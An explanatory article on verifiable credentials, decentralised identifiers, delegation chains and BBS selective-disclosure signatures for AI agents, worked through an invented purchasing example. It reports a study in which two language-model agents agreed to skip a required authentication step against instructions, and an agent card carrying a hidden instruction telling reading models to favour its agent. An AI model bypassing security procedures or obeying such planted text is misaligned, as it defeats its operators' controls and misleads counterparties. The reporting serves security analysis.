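# Verifiable Credentials for AI Agents: Selective Disclosure, Accountability and Binding to a Model Instance

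## Keys, identifiers and credentials: the background

A verifiable credential is a digital statement that one party signs and another party keeps and shows to whoever needs to see it. For example, a university can issue one for a degree, and a transport agency can issue one for a driving licence. Researchers and standards bodies now want to give such credentials to AI agents. An AI agent acts for someone and consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it.

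Suppose an unfamiliar AI agent orders 400 industrial valves from a supplier, for €18,000 on thirty days' credit, on behalf of a customer the supplier doesn't know either. Before shipping, the supplier wants to know who will be responsible for the order if it is a mistake, whether the agent is authorized to commit anyone to paying €18,000, and whether an independent party has audited the agent. The message may well include all of this, but anyone can type a company name and the words "audited in March", so the supplier needs evidence that an impostor could not have produced.

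Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance (an industry group that develops login standards), writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases. He considers it unresolved who or what is on the other end of such a transaction and how to confirm it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the same problem came up repeatedly at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. She adds that much of the discussion was not new, since standards writers have worked on authentication, delegation, accountability and privacy for decades. The tools, beginning with the key pair, are not new either.

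### Key pairs, signatures and challenges

A key pair is two matching pieces of data, a private key and a public key. *Controlled Identifiers v1.0* (Longley, Sporny et al., 2025) defines the private key as the material that can generate proofs, and the public key as the material that can verify proofs made with that private key. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A digital signature is one such proof. It is a short value computed from a message and a private key, and anyone with the public key can check it.

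Ed25519 is a widely used signature algorithm. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry et al., 2025) uses it in a prototype in which agents authenticate one another. The algorithm works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add much as it adds numbers. All users share a fixed starting point G. The signer picks a large secret number x, the private key, and publishes the point X = xG, which is the sum of x copies of G. Computing X from x is quick, but no published method can recover x from X in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, and the web standards consortium W3C is drafting quantum-resistant signatures for credentials.

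To sign a message m, the signer picks a one-time secret number r and computes the point R = rG. Next comes c = H(R, X, m), where H is a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a number nobody can predict without running it. Last, the signer computes s = r + cx, with the sum wrapping around at a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair (R, s). A verifier who knows X recomputes c and checks that

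sG = R + cX.

This holds for an honest signature because (r + cx)G = rG + c(xG). If someone changes a single letter of the message, c changes and the check fails. The number r hides x inside s, so the signer must use each r only once. If a signer used the same r for two different messages, anyone with both signatures would have two equations in two unknowns and could solve for x.

A valid signature on an old message proves little about who is writing now, since anybody can copy the message and send it again. To prevent this, the supplier issues a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before. The agent's software signs that number together with the supplier's name, and the supplier checks the result against the public key. A recording of an earlier exchange fails this check because it contains a different number. Signing the supplier's name also prevents a fraudster who poses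 as another shop from passing the agent's answer on to the supplier as his own. If the agent's software also signs the order, the supplier can keep the signed order and later show it to a court or an arbitrator.

"The agent signs" is shorthand, because a language model cannot reliably do the arithmetic that signing requires. In the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, the model calls an external tool that signs with a private key. The key is kept in a digital wallet, which in this prototype is an ordinary part of the file system.

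### Identifiers that lead to keys

At this point the supplier knows that the other side can use the private key belonging to X. It doesn't yet know who owns that key, or where to find the new one if the owner changes keys. A decentralised identifier (DID) gives the supplier a way to find the new key and is a first step towards identifying the owner.

A DID is a line of text such as did:example:123456789abcdefghi. It consists of the prefix "did", the name of a method (a set of rules for creating and looking up identifiers of that type), and a string that is unique within the method. Software known as a resolver takes the DID and returns a DID document. The simplest document contains the identifier, one public key and the purpose for which that key is valid. Longer documents list separate keys for logging in, signing statements, exercising a permission and passing a permission on to someone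 else. Longley and colleagues urge owners to keep the keys for logging in apart from the keys for permissions. Authentication establishes who someone is and authorization determines what they are allowed to do, and mistakes in authorization tend to do more harm.

Whoever can change the DID document controls the DID. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) allows the controller to be a person, an organisation or autonomous software. The subject, which is the thing the DID identifies, can be anything. The controller and subject can be different, so an operator can create a DID for its agent and keep control of the document.

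*Controlled Identifiers* allows a controller to list a key that somebody else holds, such as a device with its own key store. Longley and colleagues treat proofs made with that key as the controller's own, because the controller chose to list it. Suppose the customer in the valve order publishes a DID document for the company that lists the agent's public key for authentication. When the agent's software then answers the supplier's challenge, the answer counts as the company's. The operator cannot easily disown the key afterwards, though it can remove it.

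If an operator revokes a key in June, a supplier holding an order signed with that key in May will want to show what the DID document contained in May. Longley and colleagues explain that signatures made before a revocation remain valid only if a verifier can reliably establish when they were made and what the document contained at that time. Otherwise, someone who finds a revoked key could sign a statement today and backdate it. DID methods differ in how they support this. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method v1.0* describes a method that turns a DID into an ordinary web address and publishes every version of the document in a verifiable chain, from creation to deactivation. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues put their agents' documents on a distributed ledger, a shared record that several parties maintain, and used a test ledger that the Province of British Columbia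 operates.

A DID does not establish its holder's real-world identity. Anyone can generate as many DIDs as they like without permission, and a fraudster's DID resolves just as a bank's does. To connect a DID to a registered company, a spending limit or an audit, the supplier needs another party to attest to the connection.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

*Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main roles. The issuer creates the credential, the holder keeps it and shares it in presentations, and the verifier checks it. In the valve order, the issuer might be an audit firm. The firm tests the agent and writes down a few claims (the agent's DID, the standard it tested against, the result). It adds the date and its own identifier, signs the credential with its private key and sends it to the operator's wallet software, which is the holder.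 The supplier is the verifier.

When the supplier asks about audits, the wallet assembles a presentation, which can combine claims from several credentials and leave out those the supplier doesn't need to see. BBS signatures, a scheme designed for this purpose, let the supplier verify the issuer's signature even when some of the signed claims are hidden. The supplier looks up the audit firm's public key, checks the signature on the claims, and then checks that the presenter controls the key belonging to the agent's DID. Because the supplier doesn't have to contact the audit firm, the firm need not learn who the agent trades with.

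Different issuers suit different claims. An audit firm is a poor source for confirming whether a company exists, so the supplier might instead turn to the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of company codes. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that a recent paper from the foundation treats verifiable organisational identity as critical to payments by agents.

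According to van der Hiel's (2025) announcement of the current standard, a verifier can check that the claims come from the issuer and that nobody has tampered with them. This check doesn't establish that the claims are true. Longley and colleagues mention issuers who make mistakes or deliberately issue false statements, and a signature looks the same in either case. The supplier therefore has to decide for itself whether to trust the audit firm.

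W3C maintains the standards for both identifiers and credentials. It calls its finished standards Recommendations; a Candidate Recommendation is a complete text that still needs enough working implementations or depends on some other outside condition. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (2022), by Sporny, Longley and colleagues, became a Recommendation on 19 July 2022. Version 1.1 has been a candidate since 5 March 2026. It cannot advance until a companion specification on resolving DIDs meets its own criteria, and that companion became a candidate only on 6 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). Version 2.0 of the Verifiable Credentials Data Model became a Recommendation on 15 May 2025. W3C (2026) published a working draft of version 2.1 on 9 April, so 2.0 is the version to build on for now. The related specification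 for BBS signatures is still a candidate because the IETF has not finalised the underlying scheme. The identifier and credential standards are independent, so credentials can identify their subjects by plain web addresses, and DIDs work without credentials.

### Bearer tokens and proof of a key

Most agents today carry bearer tokens, which are much simpler than verifiable credentials. A bearer token is a string of characters that gives access to whoever presents it. The API keys that programs use to log in to online services are usually bearer tokens. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity.

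An agent uses a bearer token by sending it to a service, which could then replay it, as could anyone who reads the token in a log file. If ten agents share a token, the service cannot tell which of them placed an order. Holder binding avoids the replay problem by requiring proof of a key. The credential identifies a public key, directly or through a DID, and the verifier accepts the credential only from a party that answers a fresh challenge using the matching private key. A dishonest supplier that keeps a copy of everything the agent sent therefore cannot pose as the agent to another supplier.

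A W3C credential is not bound to its holder by default. The overview by Alkhraishi and colleagues gives the example of an alumnus credential that identifies a person called Pat by a web address. The credential contains no key for Pat, so anyone with a copy of the file could present it as easily as Pat could. An optional extension lets the issuer add Pat's public key so that a verifier can send a challenge. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare this to the photograph on a driving licence, which a police officer checks against the driver's face.

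A private key identifies its holder less reliably than a face identifies a driver, because the key is data that can be given to someone else. Sporny and colleagues concede that a holder can always transfer control by handing over the key, and that cryptography alone cannot reveal whether someone else has a copy. They expect users to add other safeguards where the stakes are high.

### Accountability, and two separate questions

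People who propose credentials for agents usually promise accountability. The word covers four requirements, and a system can meet some of them and fail the rest:

- The supplier can name a responsible party. An agent has no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so this has to be a person or an organisation.
- The supplier can check the agent's authority. A real company may stand behind the agent and still never have allowed it to spend €18,000.
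- The supplier, or a court, can attribute the act afterwards. If the operator denies having placed the order, there has to be a record that ties the order to it.
- Someone can withdraw the agent's standing, in such a way that the next supplier finds out.

A service can cancel a shared API key in seconds, but the key is a poor way to attribute a request to any one of its users. A DID with no credentials has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Every signed order can be traced to one key, but the key can't be traced to an identified person or company. A letter on company notepaper names a responsible party and may state the agent's authority, but a supplier who keeps it on file will not be notified if the company withdraws that authority.

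One open question is whether verifiable credentials can meet all four requirements for an AI agent while the operator discloses only what each counterparty needs. The supplier would learn the operator, the relevant permissions and the audit status, but not who the agent's other customers are or what else it may do. Hiding claims makes it harder to hold someone to account, and BBS signatures are a proposed way to do both.

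The other question is whether a credential can belong to one model instance (a single running copy of a model). Otsuka and colleagues point out that many copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run at once. A computer can also copy the key and the program's memory.

For a human holder, answering one of these two questions nearly answers the other, because a licence belongs to one driver, whose face can be checked. This isn't true for an agent, because the verification equation sG = R + cX includes the message, the public key and the signature, but no term for the program that computed s. The audited agent passes the check, but so does a cheaper model that the operator has put in its place, a second copy in another data centre, a ten-line script, or a thief with the key file. For the unpaid invoice, the supplier may not mind which of the operator's programs signed,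 since the operator listed the key. For the audit it matters, because the audit firm tested one particular system, and its credential verifies just as well when another system uses the key.

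## What an agent's credential says and how a counterparty checks it

Suppose the customer in the valve order is Lindemeer Pumps, an invented Dutch manufacturer, and its purchasing agent holds one credential with ten claims. The table lists the claims, the party that could truthfully sign each one, and what remains uncertain even when the signature is valid.

| Claim | In Lindemeer's credential | Who could truthfully sign it | What the signature does not prove |
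|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's legal name | Lindemeer Pumps B.V. | The company register, or someone who has just looked there | That Lindemeer runs this agent |
| Registration number | 90417725 | The same register | That the company can pay |
| Country | Netherlands | The same register | That a court judgment would be easy to enforce |
| Permitted action | Order parts and freight | A person with power to bind Lindemeer | That Lindemeer wants this particular order |
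| Spending limit | €20,000 per order | The same person | That the agent hasn't already overspent elsewhere |
| Delegating person | Anna de Wit, head of purchasing | Lindemeer for her role, an identity checker for her name | That she still has the job |
| Auditor | Norrvik Assurance | Norrvik | That Norrvik is competent and independent |
| Audit standard | Purchasing Agents 2.0 (also invented) | Norrvik | That the standard covers what worries the supplier |
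| Audit date | 12 March 2026 | Norrvik | That the agent is still the one Norrvik tested |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | The issuer, which picks the date | That the other nine claims stay true until then |

The supplier could look up the company's name, number and country in the public register, but the register doesn't link Lindemeer to this agent. A fraudster can copy a real company's number into a credential application, so a careful issuer asks someone who can speak for Lindemeer to confirm that the agent's DID belongs to the company.

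The permission and the spending limit work differently, because the right person's signature makes them true. If Anna de Wit may commit Lindemeer to orders of €20,000, the agent has that authority once she signs it over, much as a power of attorney takes effect on signature. Courts may disagree. According to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a credential can prove that a person authorized an agent in advance but cannot settle whether a particular legal system accepts this as enough human involvement.

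The audit claims are the easiest to overrate because nothing in the ten claims identifies the version of the system that Norrvik tested. Vendors retrain models and operators add tools, so Norrvik can sign an accurate statement about a system that Lindemeer replaced in April. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents by their DIDs, includes a sample credential that also omits the agent's version. The sample records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on version 0.2.1 of AgentBench, a set of test tasks for agents, with a link to the full report and a hash of the test data. The hash is presumably a placeholder, since it starts with the same seven digits as the hash of an empty file, but an issuer's signature would still cover it.

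An eleventh claim could contain a hash of the model's weights. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object to an earlier design that does this, because the hash is only as reliable as the issuer who vouches for it. An attacker who compromises the issuer can have it sign the hash of a substituted model, and no runtime check would reveal the swap. Even a correct hash identifies only the model the auditor examined, which may not be the one the agent is running.

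No single party knows all ten claims at first hand, so Lindemeer uses a credential service that collects evidence from the register, de Wit and Norrvik and signs all the claims in a single credential. The supplier has to trust that the service checked the evidence properly. Lindemeer could instead keep three credentials in the same wallet, each issued by the party that knows the facts. The supplier would then not have to trust the service, but it would have to evaluate three issuers.

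### From issuance to acceptance

To obtain the credential, Lindemeer's wallet software generates a key pair for the agent, publishes a DID and applies to the credential service. The service sends a challenge, which the wallet signs to show that the applicant controls the DID. The service then looks up Lindemeer in the register, obtains a mandate signed by de Wit and an audit certificate signed by Norrvik, and compares them with the application. It writes the ten claims and the agent's DID into a file, adds its own DID and an address where verifiers can check whether it has revoked the credential, and signs the file. The wallet checks the signature and stores the credential.

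A newly started agent has nothing to show an issuer, so in the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, the software that launches the agent gives it a basic credential. This confirms only that it is one of the organisation's agents. The agent shows it to an issuing agent in the same organisation and receives a richer credential. Outsiders cannot check the basic credential because the launcher's DID document is available only within the organisation.

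When the valve order arrives, the supplier's software replies with a list of the claims it needs and a fresh challenge. Lindemeer has good reason to have its wallet request the supplier's credentials too, because otherwise anyone posing as a valve dealer could collect information about what Lindemeer buys. The wallet then builds the presentation by enclosing the credential and signing it together with the challenge and the supplier's name. The presentation therefore contains two signatures, the issuer's on the claims and the agent's on everything.

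With an ordinary signature such as Ed25519, the wallet has to send all ten claims, because the verifier needs the entire signed text to recompute c. The claims include the spending limit, so a supplier that quoted €18,000 and sees a limit of €20,000 learns that it could have asked for more. GLEIF's paper mentions proofs that show a limit is high enough for a purchase without revealing the limit.

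The supplier's software now makes these checks:

1. The agent's signature matches a key in its DID document and covers the supplier's name and the challenge just sent.
2. The issuer's signature matches a key in the issuer's DID document, and the credential is about the DID that signed the presentation.
3. The expiry date lies in the future, and the issuer has not revoked the credential.
4. The issuer is one that the supplier trusts for these particular claims.
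5. The order is for parts or freight and costs no more than €20,000.

A program can do nearly all of this in well under a second, apart from deciding in advance which issuers to trust. But a credential can pass every check while the agent is overspending. If de Wit had set a total of €20,000 for the month, the agent could place an €18,000 order with each of ten suppliers on the same morning. All ten would see a valid credential and an amount under the limit, and Lindemeer would owe €180,000. A single supplier can check a limit per order, but checking a running total requires a party that sees all the orders.

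GLEIF distinguishes between the text of a mandate, which the issuer fixes at the start, and its state, such as how much of the limit the agent has used. A card network checks the state of an account at every payment, but on open payment systems no single intermediary can see the full state. The paper considers several candidates for tracking it, including the buyer's bank, the payment network and the buyer itself, and leaves the choice open because each has commercial reasons to want the role.

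### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The valves also need transport, so Lindemeer's purchasing agent starts a second agent to book a lorry. This freight agent needs credentials that a haulage company will accept, and the purchasing agent's software can issue them itself. It signs a credential for the freight agent's DID that permits freight orders of up to €1,500 until Friday.

The haulier receives both credentials. It checks the credential service's signature on the original, and then checks that the key belonging to the purchasing agent's DID signed the second. (If the DID document lists a separate key for passing on permissions, the haulier should insist on that one.) After the freight agent has answered a challenge, the haulier compares the two grants. If A is the set of permitted actions, L the limit per order and T the expiry time, then the link from the purchasing agent (1) to the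 freight agent (2) is acceptable only when

A₂ ⊆ A₁, L₂ ≤ L₁ and T₂ ≤ T₁.

The haulier repeats the comparison for every further link. Otsuka and colleagues state the general rule that each step may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them, since a sub-agent could otherwise gather powers that no human had granted. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, recommends granting permissions for one narrow task instead of standing authority over an account. Narrow permissions also limit the damage if a malicious web page gives the freight agent new instructions.

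Numbers and dates are easy to compare, but comparing actions requires a common vocabulary. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes the credentials of his company MolTrust, which express permissions as patterns of web addresses, so software can check mechanically whether one pattern lies inside another. A sample credential lets an agent use any address under a shop's "orders" path and bars it from the "admin" path. It also caps each transaction at 250,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), limits the agent to 20 requests an hour between 08:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, and forbids onward delegation. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also allow claims in plain language, and even images or audio, for a language model to interpret. Organisations then don't have to agree on a format, but whether "arrange transport" is narrower than "order parts and freight" depends on how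 a model interprets the words.

The narrowing rule doesn't cap the combined spending of several sub-agents. The purchasing agent could start five sub-agents and give each of them the full €20,000 per order. Every chain would satisfy L₂ ≤ L₁, but together the five could commit Lindemeer to €100,000 in one round, and no supplier would see more than one of them. The audit claims don't pass down the chain either, because Norrvik tested the purchasing agent and may not know that the freight agent exists. A haulier that requires an audit should ignore the one in the parent credential.

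GLEIF has not decided whether its proposed credential for agents should permit onward delegation, or whether every agent in a chain should get a credential directly from a human. Requiring a human signature each time would close both gaps, but then somebody at Lindemeer would have to approve the freight agent before it could book a lorry.

### Deciding which issuers to trust

Every chain of signatures starts with a key that the supplier has to trust for a reason outside the chain. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, argues that this brings back the central authorities that DIDs were supposed to make unnecessary. This is its main conceptual objection to DIDs, and it is correct, but it applies to any system of signed claims. In practice, a supplier can keep its own list of trusted issuers or rely on someone else's. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest adapting the EU's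 eIDAS regulation, which already provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

GLEIF's company codes, called legal entity identifiers (LEIs), offer a worldwide starting point. More than 3.4 million organisations have one, according to GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees the system. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential based on the code that qualified issuers provide under GLEIF's rules.

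In Lindemeer's case, a qualified issuer would give the company a vLEI, and another credential would tie Anna de Wit to the company. GLEIF has one version of this second credential for official posts, such as chief financial officer, and another for roles that a company defines itself, which would suit a head of purchasing. De Wit then signs what GLEIF calls an Agent Mandate Credential, which lists the actions the agent may take, its transaction limits, the permitted counterparties and the period of validity. The agent's identifier also derives from hers through an entry in the log of her key history, so the two are linked from the moment the agent's identifier is created. The supplier receives all these credentials and follows the signatures back to GLEIF, the one organisation it needs to trust at the start of the chain, whether it deals with Lindemeer or with a company in Chile.

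This covers the first six claims well. Kech says an agent should be able to prove its organisation's legal identity, the authority it has received and the limits of that authority, but doesn't list audits. A vLEI could confirm that Norrvik Assurance is a real company, but not that it knows how to test a purchasing agent. *AgentDID* calls for issuers "with the appropriate qualifications" to verify compliance claims, but then the supplier has to find out who awards those qualifications.

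GLEIF also considers whether the cloud provider, the operator or a specialised service should sign claims about the agent's technical set-up, such as the hash of its software package and the region where it runs. It considers the operator the most realistic choice for now, because cloud providers would first have to join its governance system. It also argues that the party that benefits from the agent should answer for the accuracy of these claims. This is a sensible way to allocate liability, but it provides weaker evidence, because an operator that secretly switched to a cheaper model would also sign the statement about which software it runs.

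The Agent Mandate Credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has yet to define its exact fields, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking one. The paper estimates that a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond to verify if the verifier has recent copies of the issuers' keys and revocation records, and several seconds if it has to fetch everything again. At 28 million consumer transactions a day, GLEIF's figure for rides, groceries and similar purchases in the United States, verifying with stored copies would need less than one server working full-time, while fetching everything each time would need several thousand. Stored copies get out of date, so a verifier that relies on them will sometimes accept a credential that the issuer has already revoked. For one order of valves, the supplier can wait a few seconds to fetch current records.

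### When language models run the checks

In the examples so far, ordinary software has handled the credentials. In 2025, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, tested language models in that role. They built two security domains, representing two organisations, with two agents in each. The agents in one domain ran on LangChain and those in the other on AutoGen, two common toolkits for building agents. Each model received a plain-language description of the procedure and could call tools to sign and verify, but it had to choose each step itself and pass every credential along as text.

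The experiment covered three procedures. In the LangChain domain, two agents authenticated each other and one then issued a credential to the other. The AutoGen agents did the same in their domain. In the third procedure, agents from different domains authenticated each other over Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, released in April 2025. The researchers ran the first two procedures 100 times per model and the third 10 times. They mention five OpenAI models but name only four (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each). Four models would make 840 runs. They set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

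GPT-4.1 completed the AutoGen and cross-domain procedures in nearly all runs but often failed in the LangChain domain. The AutoGen and LangChain instructions were largely identical, so the software around the model had a large effect. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how each toolkit connects its tools. Some agents forgot data they had received and asked for it again. Others finished authenticating and then waited indefinitely instead of moving on to the credential. In several cases, a model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute while passing a credential along. These errors invalidated the signature, so verification correctly failed.

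In one run, the agents broke the security procedure. One of them failed to authenticate, and the two agreed that one-way authentication was enough and went ahead with issuing the credential, against their instructions. This is worse than a misspelled attribute because no signature check can detect it afterwards. If the agent that failed was the one requesting the credential, it received a genuine signature on claims about a party that nobody had identified. This happened once in about 800 issuing runs when nobody was trying to cause it, but an attacker could try thousands of times and argue for an exception.

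GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from the spring of 2025. The models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they probably lose track of a credential much less often. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models, so it is unknown whether they would still agree to skip a step.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code transfer the credentials, while the model decides when to start a dialogue, what to disclose and how to interpret unusual claims. This should be faster, because looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and waiting for the models took up most of the rest. GLEIF describes a stricter separation by the company Terminal 3, in which any model may do the planning and a separate, hardware-protected program holds the keys, enforces the limits and signs.

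### The case for OAuth instead

Many engineers would use OAuth 2.0 for Lindemeer's agent instead of a verifiable credential. OAuth is the protocol behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your calendar. If the supplier has a customer portal, Anna de Wit logs in and approves the agent for orders of up to €20,000. The portal's authorization server then issues an access token, which the agent sends with each order. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a signed token with information about the user.

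In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025) extend both protocols to agents. They propose identifying an agent with a token similar to the signed one that identifies a user. They also suggest that a user could set rules on one server, which would automatically send them to all of that user's agents. This approach is attractive because companies already run these protocols at internet scale.

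*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes much the same view. It argues that most security problems with agents are old ones, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, and that the tools to fix them exist. For agents inside a company, it recommends OAuth together with SPIFFE, a system that gives each running program its own short-lived certificate. One OAuth add-on ties a token to a key, and another can express a detailed permission such as a spending limit. The post mentions neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials.

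In the valve order, OAuth even has an advantage over the ten-claim credential. The supplier issues the token itself, so it has no outside issuer to evaluate, and it can count what the agent has spent there and cancel the token immediately. But de Wit needs an account with the supplier before the agent can order anything, and the supplier has to find out who Lindemeer is some other way. With two hundred potential suppliers, she needs two hundred accounts, or the suppliers all have to trust the same login provider, which would typically learn which of them Lindemeer uses. The audit also has no obvious place here, because Norrvik has no role in the supplier's login system.

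OAuth also handles sub-agents poorly. Otsuka and colleagues judge that it works well when one party delegates to one other, but that it has no complete method for longer chains. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a draft format that would carry permissions along a chain of programs and narrow them on the way. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for delegation chains and for evidence about the agent.

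*AIP* criticizes verifiable credentials on practical grounds. It argues that most DID methods depend on a blockchain, which makes lookups too slow and unreliable for agents that delegate constantly, and notes that the payments company Block abandoned a large DID project in late 2024. In the Berlin measurements, lookups took little time compared with the language model's response, which weakens the objection about speed, at least when a model takes part in the exchange. Speed remains a fair objection for small automatic payments.

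The choice between OAuth and verifiable credentials depends mostly on whether the parties already know each other. Inside a company, or between a supplier and its regular customers, OAuth is enough and works with software that is already running. Verifiable credentials are worth the extra effort when the parties are dealing with each other for the first time, and for claims made by outsiders such as auditors.

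Both approaches describe an agent mainly through the party behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) instead proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up facts such as its safety certifications, and a supplier could report a problem with one run. The scheme would still depend on the company running the system to assign identifiers honestly.

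### What is in use in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, the Decentralized Identity Foundation published a summary of Fraser Edwards's survey of agent protocols. According to *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), developers have largely settled on A2A for communication between agents and on the Model Context Protocol for access to tools, while identity and delegation have many competing designs and no clear winner. Web Bot Auth, from the network company Cloudflare, is the most downloaded identity project. It establishes which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what it may do, and it uses neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials. Edwards runs two digital identity companies and would gain from the success of credentials, so his finding that something else is ahead deserves some weight.

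A2A leaves most of the supplier's questions open. An agent can publish a card, a file at a standard web address that describes its skills and how to reach it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains for such cards and found 310 valid ones. The count misses any cards that companies exchange privately or through registries, but public use is evidently small. The protocol makes authentication and card signatures optional, and a correctly signed card can still contain false claims. Two reviewers judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card's advertising text included an instruction for models reading it to recommend its own agent first.

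*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes that an A2A request can include credentials that show who is asking, but not the legal terms under which the agent acts. The receiving agent can therefore authenticate Lindemeer's agent but still be unable to tell whether €18,000 is within that agent's authority.

Some credential systems for agents already exist. Kroehl reports that MolTrust's service, which uses DIDs and W3C credentials, has been running since March 2026, though his company still operates the only registry. In the same month, the identity company Vouched donated a specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which renamed it KYA-OS, for "Know Your Agent Operating System". The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of compliance. The lowest lets an organisation keep its existing OpenID Connect identifiers, the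 middle requires DIDs, delegation by credential and support for revocation, and the highest adds permanent audit records. Early demonstrations have shown agents buying goods for consumers, with proof of who the buyer is and what the buyer has allowed. Payment networks are further along with their own systems. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have both been processing purchases by agents in regular operation since December 2025.

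The standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In a concept paper published on 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It plans to publish guidance but has so far produced mainly the concept paper and the blog post. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to give agents login keys tied to a user's identity, work that NIST describes as still in its early phases. At the IETF, a draft that combines existing standards into a full identity system for agents still had unfinished security sections when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

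It is unclear whether any agent system in operation uses BBS signatures. The systems with published details use other schemes. MolTrust and the Berlin prototype sign with Ed25519, A2A cards use the JSON Web Signature format, and GLEIF builds its chains in a credential format called ACDC.

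## How BBS signatures reveal some claims and hide the rest

Before Lindemeer orders any valves, its agent asks ten suppliers for a price. Lindemeer would rather not give its name yet, because the suppliers may adjust their quotes if they talk to each other and learn that the same company asked all ten. But the suppliers don't want to price jobs for anonymous bots. Four of the ten claims in the agent's credential might be enough for a quote: the country, the permitted action, the auditor and the expiry date. The agent can withhold the other six (the company's name and registration number, the spending limit, Anna de Wit's name, the audit standard and the audit date) until there is an order to discuss.

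With Ed25519, the agent has to reveal every claim. With BBS, the credential service signs all ten claims once, and the wallet computes a new proof for each supplier that reveals only the claims it chooses. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) defines the current form of the algorithm. It is revision 10 of a draft from the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), the cryptography group in the IETF's research arm.

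### What a pairing does

BBS uses the same point arithmetic as Ed25519. Someone who sees aG and bG can add them to get (a + b)G, but cannot compute abG without knowing a or b.

A pairing gets around this limit once. It is a function h that takes one point from each of two groups, G1 and G2, and returns an element of a third group, such that

h(aP, bQ) = h(P, Q)ᵃᵇ.

The pairing multiplies the numbers a and b without revealing either of them. The result belongs to the third group, which the pairing doesn't accept as input, so nobody can use the pairing to multiply it again.

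BBS needs the pairing h for only one test. Suppose an issuer has a private key x and has published W = xP₂, where P₂ is a fixed public point of G2. A verifier that does not know x wants to check whether two points of G1, A and C, satisfy C = xA. It computes h(A, W), which equals h(A, P₂)ˣ, and compares it with h(C, P₂). The two values are equal exactly when C = xA.

Few curves have a pairing that a computer can evaluate in practice, and the curve behind Ed25519 is not one of them. Looker and colleagues use the curve BLS12-381, on which a point of G1 takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32.

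### Signing ten claims

To create its keys, the credential service picks a random private key x and publishes the public key W = xP₂. It then hashes each of Lindemeer's ten claims to a number, giving m₁ to m₁₀. Each position in the list has its own fixed point of G1, called a generator, and these are labelled H₁ to H₁₀. There are two more fixed points, P₁ and Q₁. Q₁ goes with a number d, called the domain, which is a hash of the issuer's public key, the number of claims, the generators and a header. The header is text that the issuer chooses and every verifier will see.

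The service combines everything into one point:

B = P₁ + dQ₁ + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + … + m₁₀H₁₀.

This is safe only if nobody knows how the generators relate to one another. A forger who knew that H₂ = 5H₁ could raise m₁ by 5 and lower m₂ by 1 without changing B, and the signature would be valid for numbers the issuer never signed. Looker and colleagues therefore derive the generators by hashing, so that nobody, including the issuer, can choose them.

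Next the service computes a number e by hashing its private key, the ten numbers and d. The last step is a division:

A = B/(x + e).

Dividing a point by a number means multiplying it by the number's inverse, with the arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed 255-bit prime. The signature is the pair (A, e), which takes up 48 + 32 = 80 bytes however many claims there are.

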